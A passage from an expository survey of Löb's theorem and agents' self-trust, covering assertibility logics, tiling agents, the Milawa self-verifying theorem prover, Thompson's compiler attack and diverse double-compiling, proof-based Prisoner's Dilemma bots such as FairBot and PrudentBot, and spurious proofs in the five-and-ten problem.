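Weaver therefore adds a new term, *assertible*, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. If P, then P is assertible, but the axioms don't include the reverse. He also gives up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these limits, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Under M's new rule, whenever P licenses an action, "P is assertible" licenses it too.

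This solves both problems. If M proves "P, or P is provable", P is assertible either way. If every case of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the new system never shows that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. It would not be enough for the axioms to be consistent, because if we start from arithmetic with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", the new system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

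All of this justifies one action at a time. If B is to act by itself, A has to vouch in advance for every judgement B might make, which Weaver considers much harder. His simplest suggestion is to let B prove theorems but not act. A can then use the theorems under the new rule. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean letting it improve its theorem prover but not change the part that acts. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likes a similar compromise, in which a learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" but what it learns can become very powerful.

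For the case where B has to act, Weaver offers another endless countdown, using constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down forever, but any finite number of these conditions can hold together, so the whole list is consistent. A acts if it proves a statement that repeats "it is assertible that" κ₁ times before "the action achieves the goal". B needs only κ₂ repetitions. When A approves B, it adds one more, and κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. But A then knows only that success is assertible to some unspecified degree, which is less than knowing that the action will succeed.

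### Logics without positive introspection

Another approach is to find out what makes Löb's theorem hold and give part of it up. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions for it to hold of an agent's beliefs:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs.
- If it believes P and believes "if P, then Q", it believes Q.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
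- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P.

The last condition is called positive introspection. The usual logic of belief, KD45, includes this condition and also states that an agent never believes a contradiction. It is therefore a theorem that the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1. The agent believes this theorem, so it also believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it then believes that 0 = 1, which contradicts the first theorem.

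Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection for both belief and knowledge. In one of his two logics, an agent that believes P only has to consider it possible that it knows P. The agent loses certainty about its own mind, since it can believe P without believing that it does. Ahrenbach thinks this describes people better.

This doesn't save Ahrenbach's account of knowledge. In both logics, anything an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent doesn't know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know L. But that is L itself, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The proof doesn't use positive introspection. The rules for belief avoid the paradox because beliefs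 can be false. To avoid it for knowledge, Ahrenbach would have to restrict self-reference, which he thinks any humanlike agent is capable of, or drop one of the two assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents couldn't use his logics even if he repaired them. If T proves P, then T can check that proof by calculation, so T also proves that P is provable. Any system of this kind therefore has positive introspection. To avoid it, we would need agents whose beliefs are not theorems.

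### Trusting decisions that one can't predict

In the reactor example, A had to reason about every action B might take because it didn't know which one B would choose. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that we can't predict exactly what a mind smarter than ours would do. The Alignment Forum's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers couldn't predict its moves. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they could reasonably believe it was trying to win.

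*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more everyday example. Before you visit a new city, you might plan your route but not every step, because you trust yourself to manage the details when you get there. The paper describes two ways a theory of such trust can go wrong. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts everything its own reasoning produces, it is inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it may put off a task forever. According to the paper, the results up to 2019 applied only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that look for any result above a set standard.

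Löb's theorem may not apply to agents that assign probabilities instead of proving things. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates more. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm must set prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

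One result is a kind of self-trust. On the assumption that its probability for a statement will be more than 80 percent next year, the algorithm already gives the statement a probability of at least about 80 percent. Otherwise, a trader could buy the share now and expect to profit next year. The algorithm doesn't need to know what it will calculate in the meantime or assume that its future self will be right.

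The guarantee holds only approximately and in the long run, and the condition "more than 80 percent" must have a slightly blurred threshold, because an exact one would allow new versions of the liar paradox. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm also gives an agent trust only in its future beliefs, but the agent needs to trust its future decisions as well.

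Demski and colleagues proved some results about decisions by agents that use a form of updateless decision theory. These agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs they had before observing anything. Demski and colleagues define an agent as tiling if it has no motive to change itself, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required the agent to approve a successor.

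Suppose agent A could change its own code so that it always opens valve 3 when an alarm sounds. The proof that A gains nothing from this change has roughly three steps.

1. Changing the code is worth the same to A as already being disposed to open valve 3 when the alarm sounds.
2. That is worth no more than being disposed to do whatever is best when the alarm sounds.
3. A expects its future self to do whatever is best. So it can leave its code alone.

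A doesn't have to know which valve its future self will choose. But these steps rest on strong assumptions. The environment must not reward or punish self-modification itself. Each change can affect only one future response and can't force further changes. The agent must also coordinate its separate choices. Suppose an agent gets $10 for pressing the green button twice, $5 for pressing the red one twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, although it would earn more by committing itself to green both times.

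The agent must also judge its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best specific action it can now identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this almost assumes away the problem they wanted to solve. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving the code alone. The motive to self-modify disappears completely only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every response that a modification could change.

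In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin still calls for proofs, proposing that programs that inspect and modify themselves should have to supply one with each modification. She suggests that progress in software verification and language models has made this more realistic. Each proof covers one modification, so it is closer to Weaver's licence for one action than to general trust in a successor.

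### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard doubts that agents need proofs at all. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he argues that AI succeeded when it moved from logic to statistical learning, and that logical certainty makes agents too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also calls this certainty an illusion, because an agent's proof about a reactor depends on assumptions about how likely various reactors are and whether the agent's memory is reliable. If those assumptions are guesses, the conclusion is no more certain than an ordinary estimate.

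He is right about proofs concerning the physical world, such as those of the Gödel machine with a false axiom about its lever. But a proof that one program gives the same answers as another doesn't need axioms about the environment, although the computer could still malfunction. Such proofs may be most useful to an agent that modifies itself often, because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1 percent chance of ruining the agent's goal, the goal has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The agent could repair some of the damage along the way, as long as it still wanted to.

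Agents that make estimates still need an argument about trust. Demski and colleagues need strong assumptions to show that such agents would leave their own code alone.

Hibbard's second objection is that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so agents don't need a theory about infinitely many numbers. If there are only finitely many cases, one can in principle decide any statement by checking them all. A theory about finitely many numbers is consistent and complete. It also can't express "no proof leads to a contradiction", because it covers only finitely many proofs. Hibbard concludes that the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

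This avoids the theorem as Löb stated it, but it may not help the agent much. Nobody can go through that many cases, and Hibbard accepts that a real agent might have to search for ordinary proofs and fail to find them. Versions of the theorems also exist for proofs of limited length. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák studied how hard it is for a system to prove that none of its own proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. This is possible for any n, but the proof gets longer as n grows. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a limited-length version of Löb's theorem and used it to show that certain programs cooperate. So a finite agent can have some trust in a successor like itself, but this requires longer proofs.

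### How far the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Hibbard describes the Gödel machine as an ordinary utility maximiser that requires proof, and he discusses the Löbian obstacle only in connection with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents. The machine does differ from those agents in that it has a limited lifetime and has to prove only that switching is better than waiting, not that switching achieves a goal.

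The obstacle doesn't affect some rewrites. In the earlier puzzle example, the new program deletes the proof searcher, so the machine only has to work out how many puzzles a fixed program will solve. The machine's upper limit on the value of waiting doesn't depend on trusting future proofs either.

The difficulty appears when the new program keeps a searcher that can rewrite the machine again. To estimate the reward from switching, the machine has to show that later rewrites won't ruin it. The new searcher will make a rewrite only after proving that it is an improvement, but the machine can't in general justify concluding that it will be one. That conclusion is line 4 of agent A's argument.

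Comparing two futures doesn't solve this automatically. Suppose switchprog makes the searcher twice as fast and changes nothing else. The machine would find the same rewrites sooner, but this is an advantage only if the rewrites are good, which it can't prove. If switchprog gave the saved time to the puzzle solver instead, the machine could calculate the benefit, but it would still have to show that the change didn't lead to worse rewrites later.

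Because the machine's lifetime is limited, most of these theorems can be proved in principle. If the axioms give definite probabilities for everything that can happen, the expected reward from any program over a fixed number of steps is a finite calculation. The machine could trace every step of the new searcher and every rewrite it would make, but, as with the old searcher, this would take too long to be useful. Löb's theorem rules out the general argument that would have made the proof short.

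So the obstacle seriously limits how a Gödel machine can improve its own reasoning in practice, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. We prove that theorem from outside the machine by assuming that the machine's target theorems are true, and the machine doesn't have to prove this assumption. A designer could also let the machine replace its searcher after proving that the new one accepts only statements that the old one could have proved, which is how the Milawa theorem prover replaces its proof checker. This proof doesn't require the machine to show that the statements are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. But it wouldn't satisfy Schmidhuber's target theorem, which is about reward, so the designer would have to add this test as a second way to approve a rewrite.

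## The Milawa theorem prover: replacing a proof checker with one proved faithful to it

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker while it runs. Theorem provers are programs that help people find and check formal proofs, often about chips and software. Jared Davis built Milawa at the University of Texas at Austin and described it in his dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009).

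Like the kernel's eBPF verifier, powerful theorem provers are large programs that contain mistakes. Milawa is a simplified version of the prover ACL2, and Davis lists reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed in 17 releases between 1998 and 2009. One remedy is to have the prover write out every proof in tiny steps for a small checker, as BCF does with its solver. Davis wanted to avoid that work by proving once, in advance, that a powerful prover can be trusted.

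### The first checker

A proof in Milawa is a tree of steps. Each step contains a formula, the name of the rule that produces it, and proofs of whatever the rule needs. The checker goes through the tree and compares each step with its rule. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, count 13 rules and 56 basic axioms. Two of the rules are:

- *Propositional schema*: for any formula A, conclude "not A, or A".
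- *Cut*: from "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C".

With these rules we can turn "A or B" into "B or A".

1. A or B. (Given)
2. Not A, or A. (Propositional schema)
3. B or A. (Cut, from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)

The first checker is 800 lines of Lisp code, short enough for people to review. It is part of a 1,700-line kernel, which also reads the user's commands and keeps lists of definitions and theorems.

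Davis wrote the checker as a function in Milawa's own logic, so Milawa can prove theorems about it. The logic accepts a recursive function only after the user proves that it halts on every input. Otherwise someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a. Because of this rule, any new checker returns an answer on every input, as long as the computer doesn't run out of memory.

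The drawback of the first checker is that its proofs are long. Turning "P, or (A or B) or C" into "P, or A or (B or C)" can take 126 steps.

### What Milawa proves before a switch

The kernel's *switch* command replaces the current checker with a function that the user has defined. Let Level 1 be the first checker and New the proposed replacement. The kernel allows the switch only if the user has already proved New's fidelity claim:

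for every x, if New accepts x as a proof, then there is a proof p that Level 1 accepts, and p has the same conclusion as x.

Both checkers must use the same axioms and earlier theorems. The checker in use at the time must accept the proof of the fidelity claim.

Suppose New accepts the step from "A or B" to "B or A" as a single rule. Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and adds the other two lines of the derivation above. He then proved that the result is always a proof of "B or A" that Level 1 accepts. New doesn't run this function when it checks a proof. J Strother Moore, who supervised the dissertation, explains in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the long proof, because Davis has proved that it exists.

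The fidelity claim makes New sound relative to the old rules, but New doesn't have to be complete. The kernel would allow a switch to a checker that rejects everything, which would be safe but useless. Davis chose to make each of his checkers accept every step the earlier ones accepted.

The claim is about New's definition in the logic, but after the switch the kernel runs New as a Lisp program. If the program and the definition could differ, the proof might not apply to the checker that is running. The kernel therefore creates the program from the same definition and doesn't let users redefine its own functions.

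Only the checker changes. The part of the kernel that carries out switches is fixed, like Omega's rebuilding unit, and every later checker must still be proved faithful to Level 1.

### Eleven levels

Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, such as the one that derives "B or A" from "A or B". Its fidelity proof had to use only Level 1 steps, and Davis worried early on that it would be too large to produce. The proof and its supporting material came to 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes.

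Davis then used Level 2 to verify Level 3, Level 3 to verify Level 4, and so on up to Level 11. The later levels add rules for equality, splitting a problem into cases, and rewriting formulas with known theorems. A single Level 11 step can apply a series of these methods, so Level 11 is really a theorem prover.

Davis couldn't go straight from Level 1 to Level 11 because the proof would have been far too large. Each level had to add rules that would shorten later proofs but weren't too hard to verify with the current checker. Level 6 was particularly difficult. In one attempt, the proof for its case-splitting method reached 78 billion *conses*, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data. He reduced it to 759 million by putting a repeated case distinction inside a separate function.

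Davis found the proofs with the Level 11 prover, before there was any reason to trust it, and translated them for the lower levels to check. He compares relying on a prover's proof of its own faithfulness to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" Milawa avoids this by starting with Level 1, which checks a proof that Level 2 is faithful. Level 2 then checks a proof that everything Level 3 accepts has a Level 1 proof. Since Level 2 is faithful, that claim about Level 3 also has a Level 1 proof, even though nobody has written it out.

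Davis measured the benefit by building a proof of the same theorem at each level. The theorem is about the part of Milawa that does calculations, such as working out that the factorial of 5 is 120.

| Level | Size of proof (million conses) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran out of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | 1,049 | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
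| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

These times are approximate, since other people may have been using the machine. The gain also depends on the theorem. For example, Level 6 helps little with a proof that doesn't split into cases.

The complete set of proofs contains 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis tried to check it on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp system, and 11 finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. The project took four years, including about two and a half years of programming and proving.

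### Why Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the switch

Let □P mean that Level 1 accepts some proof of P, and let N(P) mean that New does. The fidelity claim is then

N(P) → □P

for every formula P. A more ambitious designer might want Milawa to prove that everything New accepts is true:

N(P) → P.

If Milawa can prove that New accepts everything Level 1 does, Löb's theorem rules out its also proving N(P) → P for every P. Milawa would then have □P → N(P) and N(P) → P, and so □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it would already prove every P, including 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

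The fidelity claim avoids the Löbian obstacle because it stops at □P.

After a switch, the kernel adds P to its list of theorems whenever New accepts a proof of P. It does this because Davis programmed it to, not because Milawa has deduced P from □P. We can justify the program from outside Milawa's logic if we believe that the logic proves only truths.

As with the Gödel machine, a consistent logic wouldn't be enough. Arithmetic with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that every formula has a proof, so it would prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts any text.

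The fidelity claim also implies that switching checkers adds no new theorems. Anything that Level 11 accepts already has a Level 1 proof, though that proof may be too long for any computer to store. A checker with the extra axiom "Milawa's logic is consistent" would accept a one-line proof of that statement, so the fidelity claim would require a Level 1 proof of it too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such proof exists if the logic is consistent. The fidelity claim would then be false, and a logic that proves only truths could not prove it. Milawa can therefore switch to a checker that uses the same axioms more efficiently, but not to one with stronger axioms, even if those axioms are true.

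### A compiler that the source code doesn't reveal

Everything so far concerns Milawa's source code, but a computer runs machine code, which a compiler usually produces from the source. The rogue compiler that Cohen discussed shows why reading source code may not be enough. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

That compiler adds its tampering to every new version of itself that it compiles, even after the attacker deletes all trace of the tampering from the source. Anyone who then reads the source finds nothing wrong.

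A Lisp system with this kind of tampering could recognize Milawa's first checker and make it accept a false formula. An ordinary bug could have a similar effect. Davis and Myreen point out that typical systems for running Lisp or the related language OCaml have 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, so the code that runs a small checker may be much larger than the checker.

In 2009, Davis responded by checking the proofs on different computers, operating systems and Lisp systems, so an attacker would have to tamper with all of them in compatible ways. This is good evidence, but the systems weren't completely independent, since two of the four Lisp systems that finished, CMUCL and SBCL, share an ancestor.

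### Proving the machine code correct

Davis later worked with Magnus Myreen to verify the software underneath Milawa. They wrote a new system for running Lisp, named Jitawa, and used another theorem prover, HOL4, to establish three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's source code follows that logic.
- Jitawa runs the source code correctly.

Together these give one theorem about the whole program. When Milawa's kernel runs on Jitawa, it prints a formula as a theorem only if the formula is true. Milawa's logic can't prove its own soundness, but HOL4 can prove it because HOL4 uses a stronger logic.

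The proof about Jitawa covers 8,200 lines of x86 machine code. This answers Thompson's objection for that part of the system, because the proof is about the instructions the processor runs, and no compiler can alter them afterwards. Jitawa contains a compiler to turn each new Milawa checker into machine code during the run, but the proof covers that compiler too.

Jitawa took five days to go through all of Milawa's levels, about eight times as long as one of the fastest ordinary Lisp systems. If Jitawa runs out of memory, it stops with an error message, so Milawa may leave a true theorem unproved but won't accept a false one.

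### Comparing compilers

David A. Wheeler developed a different reply to Thompson, *diverse double-compiling*, which tests whether a compiler's machine code matches its source code. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler A and source code S, and claims to have made A by compiling S with an earlier copy of A.

1. Compile S with an unrelated compiler, B. Call the result C₁. It will probably differ from A byte for byte, because B translates programs in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies.
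2. Compile S again, this time with C₁. Call the result C₂.
3. Compare C₂ with A. Both should be what S produces when it compiles itself, so they should be identical.

If A contains Thompson's hidden code and B doesn't, the comparison will show a difference. B can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same tampering. The compiler also has to produce the same output every time. If it includes the date, for example, C₂ and A may differ for a harmless reason.

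A match shows that A corresponds to S, but S may still contain a mistake or malicious code that a careful reader could see. Davis and Myreen's proof would rule out a mistake that made Jitawa run Lisp incorrectly. But the proof took much more work than Wheeler's method and applies only to Jitawa, whereas Wheeler's method can test an ordinary compiler without a proof that it is correct.

### What still has to be trusted

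Jitawa starts with about 400 lines of unverified C and assembly code, which allocate memory and then run the verified code. A tampered C compiler could insert an attack into this unverified part. Davis and Myreen also assume that a few outside functions read input and print output correctly. Their theorem depends on a mathematical description of the x86 processor, which a real processor may not match if it has a design fault or suffers a power surge.

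We now also have to trust HOL4 and the software that ran it. Someone also has to read the final theorem and judge whether its definitions of "true" and "proof" are right. But an error in HOL4 would matter only if it had caused HOL4 to accept a false claim about Milawa, and an attacker who tampered with HOL4 would have to anticipate the Milawa proof.

Researchers have since applied similar methods to more widely used provers. A 2014 talk, *Towards verified theorem provers*, presented Milawa alongside Ramana Kumar's work towards a verified version of HOL Light, whose kernel is only about 400 lines long. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light that they had proved sound down to its machine code. They did the proof in HOL4, which had also been used for Jitawa.

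Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues came closer to having a prover verify itself. In 2020 they used Coq, another widely used prover, to verify a checker for most of Coq's own core language. They had to assume that every computation in that language ends. This assumption implies that Coq is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Coq can't prove the assumption unless Coq is inconsistent.

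## FairBot and other agents that reason about source code before choosing

Löb's theorem prevented agent A from approving a successor that reasons as A does, and Davis had to design Milawa's switch to avoid this obstacle. But the theorem helps programs cooperate in games where they can read each other's code.

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's score first:

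| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the two play only once, standard game theory therefore predicts that both will defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could score more by submitting a different program.

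### Simulating the opponent or matching its code

An obvious choice is to submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. This works against a program that ignores its input. But if two copiers play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to keep programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates without running a simulation in a small fraction of cases, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy that move, so both players cooperate. However, a program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program 5 percent of the time.

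Another solution is to cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to one's own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. The recursion theorem guarantees that it can contain its own code for the comparison. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile because both programs defect if one player adds a comment to the code or writes the same program in another language.

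### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. One might expect them to defect, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so both searches would fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do, all of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

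Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □A means that A is provable.

1. □A → B. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. PA can verify this from FairBot 2's code.
2. □B → A, for the same reason.
3. □(A and B) → □A and □B. A proof of both statements is easy to turn into a proof of either one.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 1 to 3.
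5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. PA therefore proves A, and FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates. It also proves B, so FairBot 1 cooperates too.

The mistaken argument assumes that a proof about FairBot 2 has to follow FairBot 2's search step by step. The proof above uses only what FairBot 2 does if its search succeeds.

Because the proof doesn't compare the programs' text, FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can also use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" and still cooperates with a FairBot that assumes the opposite. The FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe, though, because it can falsely prove that an ordinary FairBot cooperates with a program that always defects.

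Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot. The proof is the same six lines, with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, present reversals like this as evidence that game theory isn't yet ready for players that can read each other's rules, including companies that read each other's bylaws.

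### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 from this game but could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

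PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second test needs the stronger system because of Gödel's second theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that it lacks such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that PA proves DefectBot defects and therefore doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates. Once FairBot or another PrudentBot has passed this test, only the first condition remains, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies again.

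With Critch's payoffs, the program in each row scores:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, PrudentBot must look at more than how the opponent treats PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that no program of this family can do both if it considers only proofs about its opponent's move against itself. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with it, so the program has the same information about both opponents and must treat them alike.

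No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards a different program. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot scores 2 against it while PrudentBot scores 1. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they couldn't turn this into a satisfactory definition of the best program. They also caution against concluding that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, since their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly intractable computations.

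### FairBot with a limit on proof length

A FairBot with no limit on its proofs can't run on a real computer, because its search never ends when no proof exists. Critch therefore studied FairBotₖ, which considers only proofs shorter than about k characters. This limit seems to make the infinite regress a bigger problem, because no proof would be short enough if each program's proof had to contain the other's.

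Critch got round this with his limited-length version of Löb's theorem. Let □ₘP mean that P has a proof of at most m characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

where the length limit f(k) grows fast enough. Then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for every k greater than K. If p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself", the program's code guarantees the premise, with f(k) = k. Two copies of FairBotₖ therefore cooperate when k is large.

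The proof fits within the limit because one general proof covers every large k. Suppose the general proof is 10,000 characters long. To apply it to a particular k, the system has to write down k, which takes about 20 binary digits when k is a million. By Critch's estimate, the proof for that k is at most about twice as long as the general proof, plus the digits and a small constant. This is far below a million characters.

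How fast f(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects the two lengths to be roughly proportional in well-designed systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. He also proved that different programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided their limits are large and allow for the length of the opponent's code.

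The theorem doesn't give a value for K or make the search practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, so a program that tried them all could not finish in any practical amount of time. A good theorem prover might find the right proof quickly, but to defect, FairBotₖ must establish that no proof exists within its limit.

Limits on proof length also complicate other matches. Without them, FairBot exploits CupodBot. FairBot needs a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but this would require PA to prove that it lacks some proof, which it can't do, so FairBot defects. CupodBot can't prove this defection for the same reason, so it cooperates and gets 0. This argument doesn't settle the limited case, because a system *can* sometimes prove that it has no short proof of something. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) resolved that case in *Formalization,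 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* with an argument based on swapping the two programs, and checked their framework in Lean.

Critch considers the objection that FairBot should defect. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither printed move can affect the other, so each would seem to gain by printing "defect". Critch replies that one FairBot can't defect while the other cooperates, because that outcome contradicts their code. But to compare its options, an agent has to consider actions that its own code may rule out, which is a problem even when there is no opponent.

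### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about its own program. The agent wants only money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own code and the rules of the world: U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10.

A proof-based decision rule chooses actions by what the agent can prove about their results. Here, the agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

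(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y),

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

With enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and ends up with $5.
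3. The second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and A = 10 is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this from the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

This is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but its claim that taking the $10 leads to a bad outcome is only vacuously true, because the proof makes the agent leave the $10 behind. The agent won't discover the mistake by thinking longer, since everything it has proved is correct.

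Some simple repairs don't help much. The agent could search for proofs from shortest to longest and take the better option according to the first one it finds. In this example it would take the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But in a world whose rules are harder to work through, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes length. Making the agent only, say, 95 percent sure that it faces this choice may not work either, since the same problem can arise when it reasons about the case where it does.

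### Doing what one has proved one won't do

A better repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, take that action immediately. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe". It uses the same trick as Cohen's contradictory virus, except that the agent defeats predictions made by its own formal system rather than by someone else's checker.

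Let T be the agent's formal system.

1. Suppose T proves "if A = 10, then U = 0".
2. From the rules of the world, T also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10".
3. Together these imply that A isn't 10, so T proves that the agent won't take the $10.
4. By the new rule, the agent takes the $10.
5. T can verify line 4 by calculation, so T also proves that A = 10. T is therefore inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10 in the ordinary way. It never has to do anything it has proved it won't do. If the agent has limited time, it must allow slightly longer proofs when it applies the new rule than when it compares the notes. Otherwise it might find a spurious proof but miss the few extra lines that lead from it to "A isn't 10".

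The rule is dangerous if T is inconsistent, because the agent could then prove that it won't jump off a cliff, and would therefore jump. The rule helps only if the actual outcome of each action can be proved in T, as it is in line 2.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a version for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This forces the agent to try each action occasionally and learn from the results. But an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken habitually. In their example, an employer can read the source code of a would-be security guard. The employer might overlook a small random chance of theft but would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal, so the guard could learn from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile.

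### Troll bridge

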